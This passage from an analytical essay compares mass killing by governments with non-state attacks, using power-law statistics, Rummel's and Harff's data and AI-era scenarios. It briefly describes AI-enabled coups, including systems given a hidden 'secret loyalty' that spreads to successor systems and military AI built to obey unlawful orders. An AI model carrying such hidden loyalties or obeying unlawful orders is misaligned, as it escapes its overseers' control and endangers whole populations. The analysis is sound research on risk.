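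The killing was also uneven over time. In *Democide Through the Years*, Rummel assigned each regime's deaths to particular years, or spread them evenly over the regime's lifetime where he had no dates. The yearly toll rises from the First World War to the Second, then falls unevenly towards its level before 1914. The non-state killing that visibly adds to the total was mainly by two groups that held territory, the White armies in the early 1920s and the Chinese communists just after 1945.

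Nobody can calculate the share of non-state groups that murdered people, because nobody knows how many groups there were. Rummel lists 77 quasi-states and groups that did. He had no counterpart to the 432 state regimes, which would be a list of all the century's rebel bands, sects and cells, including those that murdered nobody. It isn't clear that anyone could make such a list. A cell of five people that meets twice and gives up leaves no record, and a movement that splits into four factions could count as one group or four.

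The gap per organisation must be wider than the gap in totals, though. If there were 1,000 groups, they killed 518 people each on average, and the average government killed over 700 times as many. If there were 10,000, they killed about 52 each, and the average government killed over 7,000 times as many. Counting more groups lowers the average per group without changing how many people the groups killed in total. This matters for AI misuse, where the worry is that very many people would have access and a few of them would use it to kill.

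Counting deaths per participant instead of per organisation can reverse the comparison. The 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed an average of about 157 people each. An army of a million men would have had to kill 157 million people to match that rate. The attack is the most extreme on record, so it isn't a guide to the typical terrorist. But it shows that governments can be more dangerous than non-state groups as organisations even if some members of those groups kill more people each than soldiers do.

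### When an average stops being informative

Killing by governments clearly has a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme events make up most of the total, since four regimes out of 432 account for three-quarters of the deaths. By Rummel's own figures, the Soviet Union's killing of its own people lies about 17 standard deviations above the mean, which would be virtually impossible for a quantity that follows a bell curve, such as human height. Rummel wrote that it lies nearly 45 standard deviations above, but no value in a set of 432 can lie more than about 21 from the mean.

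The usual formula for such a tail is a power law:

$$\Pr(X \ge x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-a}, \qquad x \ge x_{\min}$$

Here $X$ is the number of deaths in an event, $x_{\min}$ is the smallest size at which the rule holds, and $a$ is the tail exponent. A smaller $a$ means a heavier tail. If $a$ is 1.4, events above a given death toll are $10^{1.4}$, or about 25, times as common as events above ten times that toll.

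The value $a = 1$ is special because events ten times as deadly are then exactly ten times as rare. Events that kill between 100 and 1,000 people cause as many deaths in the long run as those that kill between 1,000 and 10,000, and so on upwards without end. What an average from past data is worth depends on where $a$ lies:

- If $a$ is above 2, the average behaves as people expect. Four times as much data halves the typical error.
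- If $a$ is between 1 and 2, a true average exists but the data approach it slowly. At 1.4, halving the error takes about eleven times as much data.
- If $a$ is 1 or less, there is no true average to approach. The average of the data tends to grow for as long as people keep collecting, because sooner or later an event comes along that outweighs everything before it.

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the average so far is usually below the true average, because most samples miss the rare enormous event that would raise it. The few that include one give an average that is far too high. The ratio of state to non-state killing compares two heavy-tailed totals, so both totals have this problem.

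### Terrorist attacks

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard asked whether the attacks of 11 September were a fluke. They used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, of which 994 killed at least ten people. For those 994 attacks, they estimated a power law with a tail exponent of 1.4, which describes the probability of at least a given number of deaths. They reported it as 2.4, the equivalent exponent for the probability of an exact number of deaths. A power law with this tail has a finite mean but infinite variance.

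They removed the 11 September attack on New York from the data. The largest remaining event was a truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people. They then drew a random sample of the same size from the remaining attacks, allowing repeats, so some attacks appeared several times and others not at all. They fitted a curve to the tail of that sample and calculated the chance that at least one attack would kill 2,749 people or more. They repeated the sampling, fitting and calculation 10,000 times and averaged the results.

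In a simplified calculation using the power law, an attack that kills at least ten people has a chance of $(2749/10)^{-1.4}$, or about 0.0004, of killing at least 2,749. With 994 such attacks, the chance of at least one that large is about 32 percent.

With a power law, the full method gave a 30 to 35 percent chance of an attack at least as deadly as 11 September over forty years, depending on where the tail was set to start. Two other curves that fit the data about equally well gave 19 and 11 percent, so the published range is 11 to 35 percent. The uncertainty is wider than this range, since the 90 percent interval for one version of the power law runs from 18 to 67 percent. Under every version, 11 September was not a freak event, and anyone who discards it as an outlier will underestimate terrorism.

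International terrorist attacks, in which the killers and the target came from different countries, are more worrying. They make up 12 percent of the data and have a tail exponent of about 0.93. If this estimate is right, their death tolls have no finite average, because the exponent is below 1, and a count of past deaths would be close to useless for estimating future ones.

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack as large as the one on New York between 2012 and 2021. They estimated 19 to 46 percent if the world had about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, as in 2007, 4 to 12 percent if it had 400, and 64 to 94 percent if it had 10,000. No such attack happened. The closest was the Islamic State's murder of at least 1,570 prisoners at Camp Speicher. This is weak evidence about the forecast's accuracy, because it covers only one decade and a chance of 19 to 46 percent is consistent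 with either result.

The model treats each attack as a separate draw from one unchanging distribution. Paddock's *Editorial* (2013), which introduced the paper and the responses to it, reports that discussants questioned this assumption. Some evidence supports the assumption, since the share of deadly attacks that killed at least ten people stayed near 8 percent while the number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of Iraq and Afghanistan. But stability over forty years of bombs and guns is no reason to expect the same distribution after weapons change. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) objects more broadly to predicting rare events from previous history alone. Clauset and Woodard also say the process is unlikely to stay the same in the long term, and they list technology among the things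 that change.

The data also include few attacks of any size with chemical and biological weapons, the weapons people fear most. From these few cases, the model estimates a 2.3 percent chance of at least one such attack as large as the attack on New York over the forty years, with an interval from zero to 8.5 percent.

### Wars and the worst dictatorships

The tail for wars is even heavier. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 events since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Most are wars, but the data include the killings under Stalin and Mao, so they overlap with Rummel's. The paper estimates a tail exponent of about 0.67, well below 1.

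Read literally, that means an infinite average, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb therefore transformed the death tolls in a way that leaves ordinary tolls almost unchanged but sends the largest possible toll, the whole world population, to infinity. They fitted a heavy-tailed curve to the transformed tolls, converted it back, and computed the average it implies, which they call the "shadow mean". For conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people, after scaling all tolls to today's population, the recorded average is 17.7 million deaths and the shadow mean is 36.9 million. So the recorded average is about half of what they think one should expect from a conflict of that size.

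The results depend heavily on scaling past death tolls to the modern world population. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China may have killed 13 million people when the world had about 240 million, which becomes 390 million dead in a world of 7.2 billion. Cirillo and Taleb concede that the 13 million could be ten times too high, since it comes from a tax census and the rebellion may have left fewer officials to count people. They find that the exponent hardly changes when they vary the death tolls within the historians' ranges or drop a tenth of the larger conflicts at random. In under 1 percent of those trials, the exponent falls into the range where an average exists, mostly when the trial drops events like the two world wars. That is fairly convincing evidence for the exponent, but the shadow mean is less certain because it depends on the shape of the curve for events larger than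 any that have happened.

The dispute is mostly about Cirillo and Taleb's conclusion on the "long peace", the absence of wars between great powers since 1945. Steven Pinker and others take it as a sign that violence has declined. Cirillo and Taleb found that conflicts with at least 5 million dead came about 93 years apart on average, with gaps that varied enormously. If such wars occur at random at that rate, a gap of sixty years has a probability of about one half, so a few quiet decades are little evidence of a decline. They also found no trend in how often large conflicts began after 1500. A later version of the study, in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), reaches the same conclusion, and *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of forecasting methods, supports it.

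*Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) reports no decline in the raw sizes of wars between 1816 and 2007, but a test based on proportions gave some evidence of a decline from 1947 onwards. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) points out that the direction of the trend can reverse depending on the type of conflict, the variable and the definition of change.

Cirillo and Taleb are justified in saying that the data provide no evidence for or against a structural change, but they go too far when they add that humanity has been "as violent as usual" for five hundred years. If large wars are so rare that sixty years cannot reveal a decline, then failing to find one is not evidence that nothing has changed. Nuclear weapons, for example, could have made great wars both rarer and much worse, and no statistical test on the wars so far would detect that.

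This heavy tail counts against the view that the old tolls exaggerate the danger from governments. The ratio of state to terrorist killings without Stalin, Hitler and Mao can't be treated as the normal one, because with a tail this heavy the total has no normal level to return to. The years since 1989 may simply be a gap between extreme events. The past average also leaves out the possibility of a government that kills more people than any before it, or a terrorist attack worse than any so far.

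### How likely a catastrophic attack would have to be

Even a small risk of an extreme attack could make the expected toll of non-state killing equal to that of government killing. Rummel's 169 million deaths over 88 years average about 1.9 million a year. A 1.9 percent yearly chance of a non-state attack that kills 100 million people has the same expected toll, and amounts to one such attack about every 52 years.

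No non-state attack has come anywhere near that size in the past hundred years, which limits how high the yearly chance can have been. If the chance was $p$ in every year, the probability of a hundred years without such an attack is $(1-p)^{100}$. This falls to 5 percent when $p$ is about 3 percent, so at 95 percent confidence the record rules out only yearly chances above roughly 3 percent. With a yearly chance of 1.9 percent, a century would pass without such an attack about one time in seven, so the absence of one does not by itself rule out parity between the two dangers.

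The answer depends on the size of the imagined attack:

| Deaths in one attack | Yearly chance needed to equal 1.9 million deaths a year | Does a century without one rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 19% | Yes |
| 65 million | 3% | Borderline |
| 100 million | 1.9% | No |
| 1 billion | 0.19% | No |

Parity between non-state and government killing is therefore possible only if non-state attacks would each kill more than about 65 million people. To produce parity, smaller attacks would have to be so frequent that the world would almost certainly have seen one.

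The choice of baseline, especially the years it covers, matters as much. If the expected toll of governments is twice the recorded one, as Cirillo and Taleb's correction for large conflicts would loosely suggest, the annual break-even chance of an attack that kills 100 million people doubles to 3.8 percent, which is high enough for a century without such an attack to rule it out. If the baseline is instead the roughly 20,000 civilians a year that governments have killed by direct violence since 1989, according to rough Uppsala figures, the break-even chance drops to about one in 5,000.

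None of this makes 1.9 percent a plausible estimate. The limit of 3 percent comes from counting zero attacks in a hundred years, and that count is just as compatible with a chance of one in a million, or with no chance at all. Extending Clauset and Woodard's curve with a tail exponent of 1.4 puts the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100 million people at about one in 38 million, which is hundreds of thousands of times below break-even. This assumes 2,000 deadly attacks a year, about 165 of which kill ten people or more.

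A statistician might reasonably distrust that number either way, because it extrapolates a curve to an event 36,000 times larger than the largest attack used to fit it. Nobody can kill 100 million people with truck bombs. An attack on that scale would need something that spreads or multiplies by itself, such as a contagious pathogen, and the size of an epidemic has little to do with the size of past bombings.

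The calculation based on a century without such an event has a similar flaw, since it assumes that the chance was the same every year. For most of the twentieth century, no group could have made a weapon capable of killing 100 million people, so those years provide no evidence about the risk once a group can. Whether AI would let a group make one depends on biology, laboratories and the people who might want to use them. If it would, only the years in which such a weapon is feasible count as evidence, and there may have been very few so far.

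## Whether the causes of mass killing by states carry over to states with advanced AI

The governments that killed people by the million in the twentieth century had leaders who answered to no court, parliament or opposition. These leaders controlled who could eat and who could travel, and hundreds of thousands of officials, guards and soldiers obeyed them. Censors kept the killing out of the newspapers. War or revolution gave it cover, and the leaders held ideologies that treated certain people as obstacles. The worst of these regimes also had many years in which to kill. Stalin ruled for about a quarter of a century and Mao for 27 years. Advanced AI could strengthen some of these conditions, weaken others and leave a few unchanged, so it matters which of them did most to cause the killing.

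### What the statistics show about causes

Rummel also tested which kind of power best predicted how many of their own people the 214 regimes in his sample killed. One measure, which he took mainly from the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr, recorded how far a ruler monopolised political office. Another recorded how far the regime controlled the rest of society as well. An absolute monarchy such as Saudi Arabia can monopolise office more than the Soviet Union did but control society much less. Control of society was the better predictor. The fit improved when Rummel squared this measure, which means that killing rose faster as a regime approached total control. Fifteen regimes in the lowest of five power groups killed fewer than 1,000 of their own people, compared with only one in the highest group.

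If Rummel is right, AI is dangerous even where it doesn't change who holds office, because cameras, phone records and automated censors extend a government's reach into daily life. One weakness of his result is that people call a regime totalitarian partly because of its terror, so the measure partly includes what it is used to predict. It also explains little of the killing of foreigners, which hardly correlated with any of the political measures. Rummel called the result provisional until he had allowed for war, ethnic divisions and culture. In later tests he still found power the best predictor, with involvement in war and rebellion second.

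Wayman and Tago (2010), in *Explaining the onset of mass killing, 1949-87*, compared results from Rummel's data with results from Harff's. Autocracies, especially communist ones, were more prone to mass killing in Rummel's data, but the link was not statistically significant in Harff's, probably because Harff used a narrower definition.

In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, Harff (2003) studied 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997 to find what distinguished the 35 that led to genocide or politicide. She measured conditions one year before the killing began. Six raised the risk: severe political upheaval, an earlier genocide in the same country, a ruling ideology that excluded some group, autocratic rule, leaders from an ethnic minority, and little trade with the outside world. A model using all six classified 74 percent of the cases correctly. Predicting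 "no genocide" every time would have been right in 72 percent of cases but missed every genocide and politicide, so the model is useful only to the extent that it identifies those 35.

Harff's model has not worked very well as a forecast. Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, re-examined it when more than ten years of new data were available and found that it gave no usable forecast without adjustment. Hazlett also questioned two of its six conditions, earlier genocide and the ethnic character of the ruling elite. And because Harff studied only countries already in turmoil, her model can't show how a secure government would behave in peacetime. The model is more informative about timing. Almost all the genocides of the previous half-century took place during or just after a civil war, revolution or collapse, and a struggle for control of a country's AI systems could produce a crisis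 of that kind.

Valentino thinks the type of regime explains much less. In *Final Solutions* he argues that people overrate ethnic hatred, undemocratic government and social breakdown as causes. In his view, a small group of leaders usually decides on mass killing as a brutal means to a political or military end, often without active public support. Stanton's review of the book describes this decision as a rational choice by elites who see a threat to their dominance. Most dictatorships never kill on a huge scale, so dictatorship can't be enough on its own, which supports Valentino's argument.

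Rummel and Valentino can both be right if unchecked power gives leaders the opportunity to kill and their aims supply the motive. AI plainly affects the opportunity, but its effect on the motive is much less clear. People who make opposite predictions about a dictator with AI mostly disagree about its effect on motive.

### Food, information, ideology and war

In 1933 Stalin needed police at railway stations to stop starving peasants from leaving Ukraine. A government that can block a person's electronic money, identity card and train ticket from a single office could stop people from leaving with far fewer police, and could choose which individuals to stop.

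That precision might lower the number of deaths. Soviet officials killed by quota partly because they didn't know who their enemies were, and the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argued in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) that armed groups kill indiscriminately where they lack information. A secret police force with good surveillance could arrest the forty people who might organise a protest and leave their neighbours alone, so the government would kill fewer people while controlling everyone more tightly.

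*From Repression to Genocide*, a paper on the Peace Research Institute Oslo's website, treats mass murder as the last stage of an escalation in which leaders gradually take away a group's rights before killing its members. Its statistical tests use Harff's cases from 1955 to 2001. The theory is compatible with AI making mass killing either more or less likely. If escalation is the usual route, AI that makes repression easier could lead to more mass killing by making the early stages more common. But if leaders escalate because milder repression has failed, AI that makes milder repression succeed could lead them to stop at an earlier stage.

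AI can read and block far more messages than human censors can, which would help a government hide a massacre. But it can also estimate a harvest from satellite images, and a ruler who looked at those estimates would be harder to fool than Mao was in 1958. Better information makes accidental famine less likely, but it does not prevent a famine that the ruler wants, and it might help the ruler find hidden grain.

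AI has no obvious effect on whether leaders believe that some class or race has to disappear, although it can make the belief easier to spread. It is more likely to affect war. Generals who expect a rival's AI to act within minutes have a reason to hand over decisions to their own AI, and a country that fears it is losing an AI race may strike early. Harff found that trade protects against mass killing, and this protection could weaken if automated industry made a country less dependent on foreign goods and customers. This effect is speculative, since AI has so far made countries more dependent on foreign chips.

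### Officials and soldiers who can refuse

Past rulers could not guard, starve or shoot a million people without others to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refused. When hardliners in the Soviet government tried to seize power in August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Rulers also needed ordinary workers to pay taxes and make weapons.

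*Extreme power concentration*, by 80,000 Hours, argues that AI could end the dependence of those in power on workers and citizens. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. If AI systems did that kind of work, a small group could attempt something comparable without persuading a large workforce that it was acceptable. An elected government would no longer depend on its citizens' taxes, and citizens who opposed it could not put pressure on it by withholding their labour or match its army by force.

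*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how such a seizure of power might happen. It is the research paper behind 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*. Human soldiers may mutiny against an unlawful order, but a military might design automated weapons to obey any order. A head of state could insist on systems that obey one person instead of the law. An AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty that customers fail to detect, and those systems could pass it on to later systems they help build. A hacker could take over many weapons at once. The plotters might not need a large force. 80,000 Hours points out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to take a country when the rest of the army did not intervene.

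Human refusal has been a poor protection against massacre, however. In July 1942 the commander of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of nearly 500 mostly middle-aged men, told them to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a town in occupied Poland. He offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. The historian Christopher Browning found in *Ordinary Men* (1992) that only about a dozen accepted at once. The others killed some 1,500 people that day, although some of the men slipped away after the shooting started.

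Valentino similarly argues that leaders often don't need active public support for mass killing. Soldiers' refusal to obey seems to work best when they face a crowd of their compatriots or aren't sure who will be in charge the following week. If so, automation would remove a strong protection against coups, but a much weaker one against the murder of minorities and foreigners.

Designers could restore this protection by training military AI to refuse unlawful orders, and 80,000 Hours recommends work on this. Such a system might refuse more reliably than the men of Battalion 101. But every copy would be trained to refuse in the same way, so whoever controlled the training could remove the refusal from the whole army at once. A general who wants human soldiers to fire on a crowd has to overcome each soldier's reluctance separately.

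China's government has already used AI for large-scale repression in Xinjiang, the home of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs. The region's police use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from cameras, checkpoints and phones, and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the system's police app and reported in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) that the grounds for suspicion included using too much electricity and avoiding the front door. According to a leaked official bulletin, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", which meant internment, and put another 706 in criminal detention.

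Much of the platform seems to have run on simple rules, such as flagging anyone who drove a car registered to someone else. It picked many of the targets, but people still carried out the arrests, and the region advertised close to 100,000 new security jobs in about a year. In the rest of China too, AI has mainly strengthened existing police forces. Martin Beraja and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. There is good evidence that AI makes a large police force more effective, but it is still a prediction that AI will let a ruler do without one.

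### Whether a secure ruler would kill less

In the most extreme case, one person would control an obedient superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, and would have no rivals left. Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that such a ruler would probably treat people well. The argument runs as follows:

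1. Most deaths under dictators came from ignorance and mismanagement, above all in famines.
2. Rulers were deliberately cruel mainly because they feared for their own lives or wanted something their subjects had.
3. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have accurate advice, complete safety and almost unlimited wealth.
4. Most people, including most powerful people, feel more goodwill than malice towards others.
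5. So a ruler without the old reasons for cruelty would probably be generous, and would become more so over time.

Herd illustrates the effect of false reports with a Soviet party chief in Ryazan who promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production. He slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years, and later killed himself. Herd's example of greed is the Russian nobles, who seem to have exploited their serfs most when they faced financial ruin themselves, but Herd knows about this period only from asking AI models. Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent and the chance of a very bad one at 1 to 10 percent, but admits that these are guesses.

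The essay is less favorable to dictators than its title suggests. Herd would prefer not to build a superintelligence until people understand it better, and supports wide access to models that can't yet threaten humanity. One ruler with a superintelligence looks safer to Herd only compared with a world in which many people have AI that can invent new weapons or build still more powerful AI.

Herd wrote it while debating another LessWrong user, cousin_it, who thinks that rulers treat people worse the more power they have over them. King Leopold II ruled the Belgians tolerably while his rule over the Congolese was murderous, so his character and personal safety can't explain the difference. It also doesn't help people if a ruler doesn't need their work. The United States had little need for Native Americans' labour and drove them off their land. A ruler with ample resources might still prefer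 some subjects to others, or try to remake all of them to fit a religion or ideology. cousin_it also doubts that good advice from AI would help, because rulers prefer AI that agrees with them.

The examples of Leopold and the United States don't settle the matter, because both involved material gain, rubber in one case and land in the other, and Herd argues that such gains would no longer be worth a crime. A better test is killing from which the rulers had little to gain. The German government murdered Jewish workers during a war in which it was desperately short of labour, and transported victims on trains that its army could have used. It did this because of what its leaders believed, and wealth or safety would not have changed those beliefs.

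Herd's claim about famine is also too strong. Herd writes that famines from poor management killed at least ten times as many people as malice did, but adds that this depends on how one classifies deaths that rulers accepted as a side effect. The century's famines together killed about 70 million people, while Rummel's total for killing by governments is about 130 million without the main famines, even using the archival figure for Soviet camps. In Stalin's Soviet Union, famine did kill more people if one relies on archival counts of executions and deaths in custody, but only roughly two to four times as many, and some of that famine, above all in Ukraine, was not accidental.

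The Great Leap famine, with its false harvest reports, fits Herd's account much better. Mao might also have listened more to an adviser that could never become a rival than he did to Peng Dehuai at Lushan. But Peng's warning was truthful, and Mao chose to punish him for it. Caplan's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) gives a similar example, in which Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Accurate advice prevents a disaster only if the ruler wants to hear it, and Herd concedes that a ruler could order the AI to flatter.

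By 1937 Stalin had defeated every serious rival, but the worst of the purges known as the Great Terror was still to come. The historian Oleg Khlevniuk explains the Terror as an attempt to destroy a possible "fifth column" before a war with Germany or Japan. On that reading, Stalin killed out of fear, as Herd's theory predicts, and a ruler with no foreign enemies would have had less reason to kill. But Stalin saw plots everywhere even though he was about as safe from his own subjects as a ruler can be. Safety doesn't remove this motive unless the ruler also feels safe, and a dictator whose power depended on AI would have new things to worry about, such as whether the AI's builders had made it secretly loyal to someone else.

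Caplan's reading of history is also hard to reconcile with Herd's. Caplan argues that totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of the state. In his view, Soviet and Chinese communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came later, when conditions were better. If he is right, complete security would make a ruler who wants to remake humanity more dangerous, since nobody could make him stop. 80,000 Hours accepts that permanently secure leaders would have no rational reason to torture dissidents, but notes that spite and fanaticism would remain.

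How rulers become secure may matter more than how they behave afterward. Even if Herd is right about a ruler with no rivals, someone has to defeat those rivals first, and Herd expects that the transition could be rough. Most of the killing that scholars have studied took place during or soon after such struggles. While several governments and factions compete for advanced AI, they will have much the same reasons to fear one another as rulers had in the twentieth century. The record of state killing is therefore more relevant to a contest for control of AI than to any settled order that might follow.

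### Harm that a death toll leaves out

Rummel's method counts killings, so it would record very little in Xinjiang. Researchers estimate that the authorities interned around a million people, and the United States government has called the campaign a genocide, partly because officials forced sterilisation and birth control on Uyghur women. There is no evidence of killing on a similar scale. A government that can watch everyone may not need to kill many people, so the worst AI-enabled state abuse might kill few people.

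Caplan worries mainly about how long a totalitarian regime could last. His chapter concludes that past totalitarian regimes were short-lived mostly by luck. The Nazis lost power only because they lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors then relaxed the system. Khrushchev, for example, released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers. Caplan thinks that successors relaxed the system chiefly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut itself off from those countries, as North Korea has, but then it would fall behind them and might eventually lose a war.

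Two developments could remove these weaknesses. A world government, or a world in which every state was totalitarian, would leave no freer countries for comparison. Technology could also solve the problem of succession, for example through a treatment that kept the leader alive indefinitely. Caplan thinks the danger to a totalitarian system comes from secret sceptics inside the ruling party, whom brain scans or genetic tests might one day expose. He thinks surveillance of the public would add little, since the Soviet Union after Stalin kept order by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Caplan wrote before modern AI and gave AI little attention, but an AI that judged officials' loyalty from everything they write would also expose the sceptics.

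Caplan's 5 percent chance of a lasting totalitarian world government within a thousand years is a judgment based on the history above, and he describes it as partly guesswork. If genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, he lowers the figure to 3 percent if parents make the choices and raises it to 10 percent if governments regulate them extensively. The number of countries affects his estimate far more. He puts the risk at 0.1 percent if that number does not fall and at 25 percent if it falls to one. If those were the only two possibilities, his overall figure would imply about a 20 percent chance of a single world state.

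Spread evenly over the thousand years, Caplan's 5 percent comes to about 0.5 percent a century, close to the 0.3 percent that 80,000 Hours estimates for roughly the next hundred years. The agreement adds little support to either figure, because 80,000 Hours had read Caplan and both figures rest on guesses. 80,000 Hours also thinks permanent totalitarianism is fairly unlikely, since a regime would have to overcome serious technical problems and resistance from its own citizens and other countries. Caplan seems calm about the risk, and wrote in an Econlib post that anyone who feared for their own future because of the chapter was taking him too seriously.

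Caplan also considered whether a breakthrough in AI could let one country subjugate the others, a possibility the philosopher Nick Bostrom had raised with him. He thought it highly implausible, because modern communications would spread the breakthrough before the leading country could use it. People who expect AI to speed up AI research disagree, because a lead of a few months might then be enough. His assumption that a breakthrough would spread in time has probably held up worse than any other in the chapter, although open-weight models do spread many advances within months.

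A small probability can still matter if the harm is large enough. The Soviet Union had about 200 million people on average and lasted roughly 70 years, so people spent some 14 billion person-years under its rule. A totalitarian state with eight billion subjects would pass that figure in less than two years. There is no agreed way to weigh a year of oppression against a death, and people can reasonably disagree about it. But if each year of oppression counts for anything, a permanent world dictatorship would be worse than all the killing in Rummel's tables, even if it never executed anyone. Caplan thinks a bloodless version is possible, because drugs or genetic engineering might produce people who want to obey.

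### The school in Minab

A death toll that counts only intentional killings can also leave out people whom a government's weapons kill. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), the American military used Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

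AI's role in the strike is disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, and that he said a human makes the final decision. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

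If the military hit the school because its information was out of date, the deaths are not democide, because Rummel left out civilians killed by a bomber's mistake. Under Harff's rules, the killings in a genocide or politicide are "never accidental", and a single attack would not qualify even if it were deliberate.

Ignored warnings would make the case harder to judge, since Rummel's definition includes reckless disregard for life. He would probably still have wanted evidence of more than one bad strike. If commanders knew that their target lists often contained schools and homes, and kept bombing from those lists at the same pace, this would start to resemble the indiscriminate bombing he did count.

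Automated targeting makes this kind of recklessness difficult to prove. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many teams can work at once, so that figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. Still, a system that proposes targets faster than people can check them will produce wrongful deaths at a fairly steady rate, even though nobody involved wants to kill a child or knows that one is there. Rummel's rules would exclude most of those deaths.

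## Whether non-state attacks stay small once capable AI is widely available

Terrorists and other non-state attackers have usually killed few people at a time. Whether this continues depends on what has limited them so far. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, split the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into three terms:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{attempt rate} \times \text{success rate} \times \text{severity}$$

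The attempt rate is how often people try such an attack, the success rate is the share of attempts that work, and severity is the harm a successful attack does.

The number of attempts, the chance of success and the deaths per success need separate estimates for each kind of attack, because one rare kind can cause more expected deaths than all the others combined. Suppose people attempt 1,000 ordinary attacks a year, half of them succeed, and each success kills five people. That makes 2,500 deaths a year. Now suppose that once a century somebody tries to start a pandemic, with a 10 percent chance of success, and that a success would kill 30 million people. This adds 0.01 × 0.1 × 30 million, or 30,000 expected deaths a year, twelve times as many as the ordinary attacks.

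### Why attacks have stayed small

Few people attempt terrorism. Hadshar (2022), in *How big are risks from non-state actors?*, divided the yearly number of attacks in START's database from 2010 to 2019 by the size of various populations. Worldwide there was about one attack a year for every 700,000 people, and in Western countries about one for every 3 million. The highest rate Hadshar found was about 60 attacks a year per million people, for self-described nationalists in Northern Ireland. Even groups Hadshar defined partly by a belief that violence is sometimes justified had at most a few tens of attacks a year per million members.

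Hadshar warns that the groups are not directly comparable and that some of the population figures are poor. The rates also count attacks rather than attackers, and one organised group can carry out dozens. More importantly for AI risk, most of these attacks killed nobody, and very few of the people behind them wanted to kill as many as possible, so the rate of attempts at mass killing must be far lower. Hadshar still doesn't find the figures reassuring, since one attack per 700,000 people comes to more than 11,000 a year in a world of eight billion.

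Derrick Tin and colleagues, in *Bioterrorism* (2022), found 33 biological attacks in the same database for 1970 to 2019, or about one in every 6,000 attacks recorded. Together they killed nine people.

One reason is that most groups prefer weapons they can rely on. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), a brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. A group that experiments with something new risks wasting scarce money, embarrassing itself and attracting the police. Most groups also have supporters they don't want to kill. A contagious weapon is so deadly because it spreads, but an epidemic could reach those supporters as easily as the enemy, which makes such a weapon unattractive to a movement with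 political aims.

Some people have no such supporters. Byman and Subrahmanian worry most about cults that want the world to end and about people the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremists", who hate society as a whole and want it to collapse.

Aum Shinrikyo, the sect behind the Tokyo subway attack, belonged to this category and had far more resources than a typical terrorist cell. It had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and assets that investigators put at hundreds of millions of dollars. For years the Japanese police barely interfered with it. Its attempts at biological attacks killed nobody. Its nerve agent programme, which had its own buildings and staff, killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 in Tokyo the next year. The two attacks together killed about as many people as a single gunman sometimes does.

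People draw opposite lessons from this. If Aum's scientists failed because they lacked particular knowledge, a good AI adviser might have made the sect much deadlier. But Aum also had problems that advice alone would not have solved. Its leader expected quick results and gave important work to people he trusted, whether or not they were suited to it, and the sect rushed the Tokyo attack because it expected a police raid. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), describe a programme in which both kinds of failure mattered. The case shows that money and scientists are not enough, but it can't show how much difference better advice would have made.

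Attackers' aims can also keep the death toll low, as two American cases show. In 1984 followers of the guru Rajneesh contaminated restaurant food in Oregon to keep voters at home during a local election. They made 751 people ill and killed nobody. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who would already have had the expertise that people fear AI will supply. Some of the letters told the recipients to take penicillin, which suggests that he was not trying to kill as many people as possible.

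### AI assistance on paper and in the laboratory

The most direct evidence about the success rate comes from studies that give some beginners access to AI and others only the internet. The first group's extra success is called uplift.

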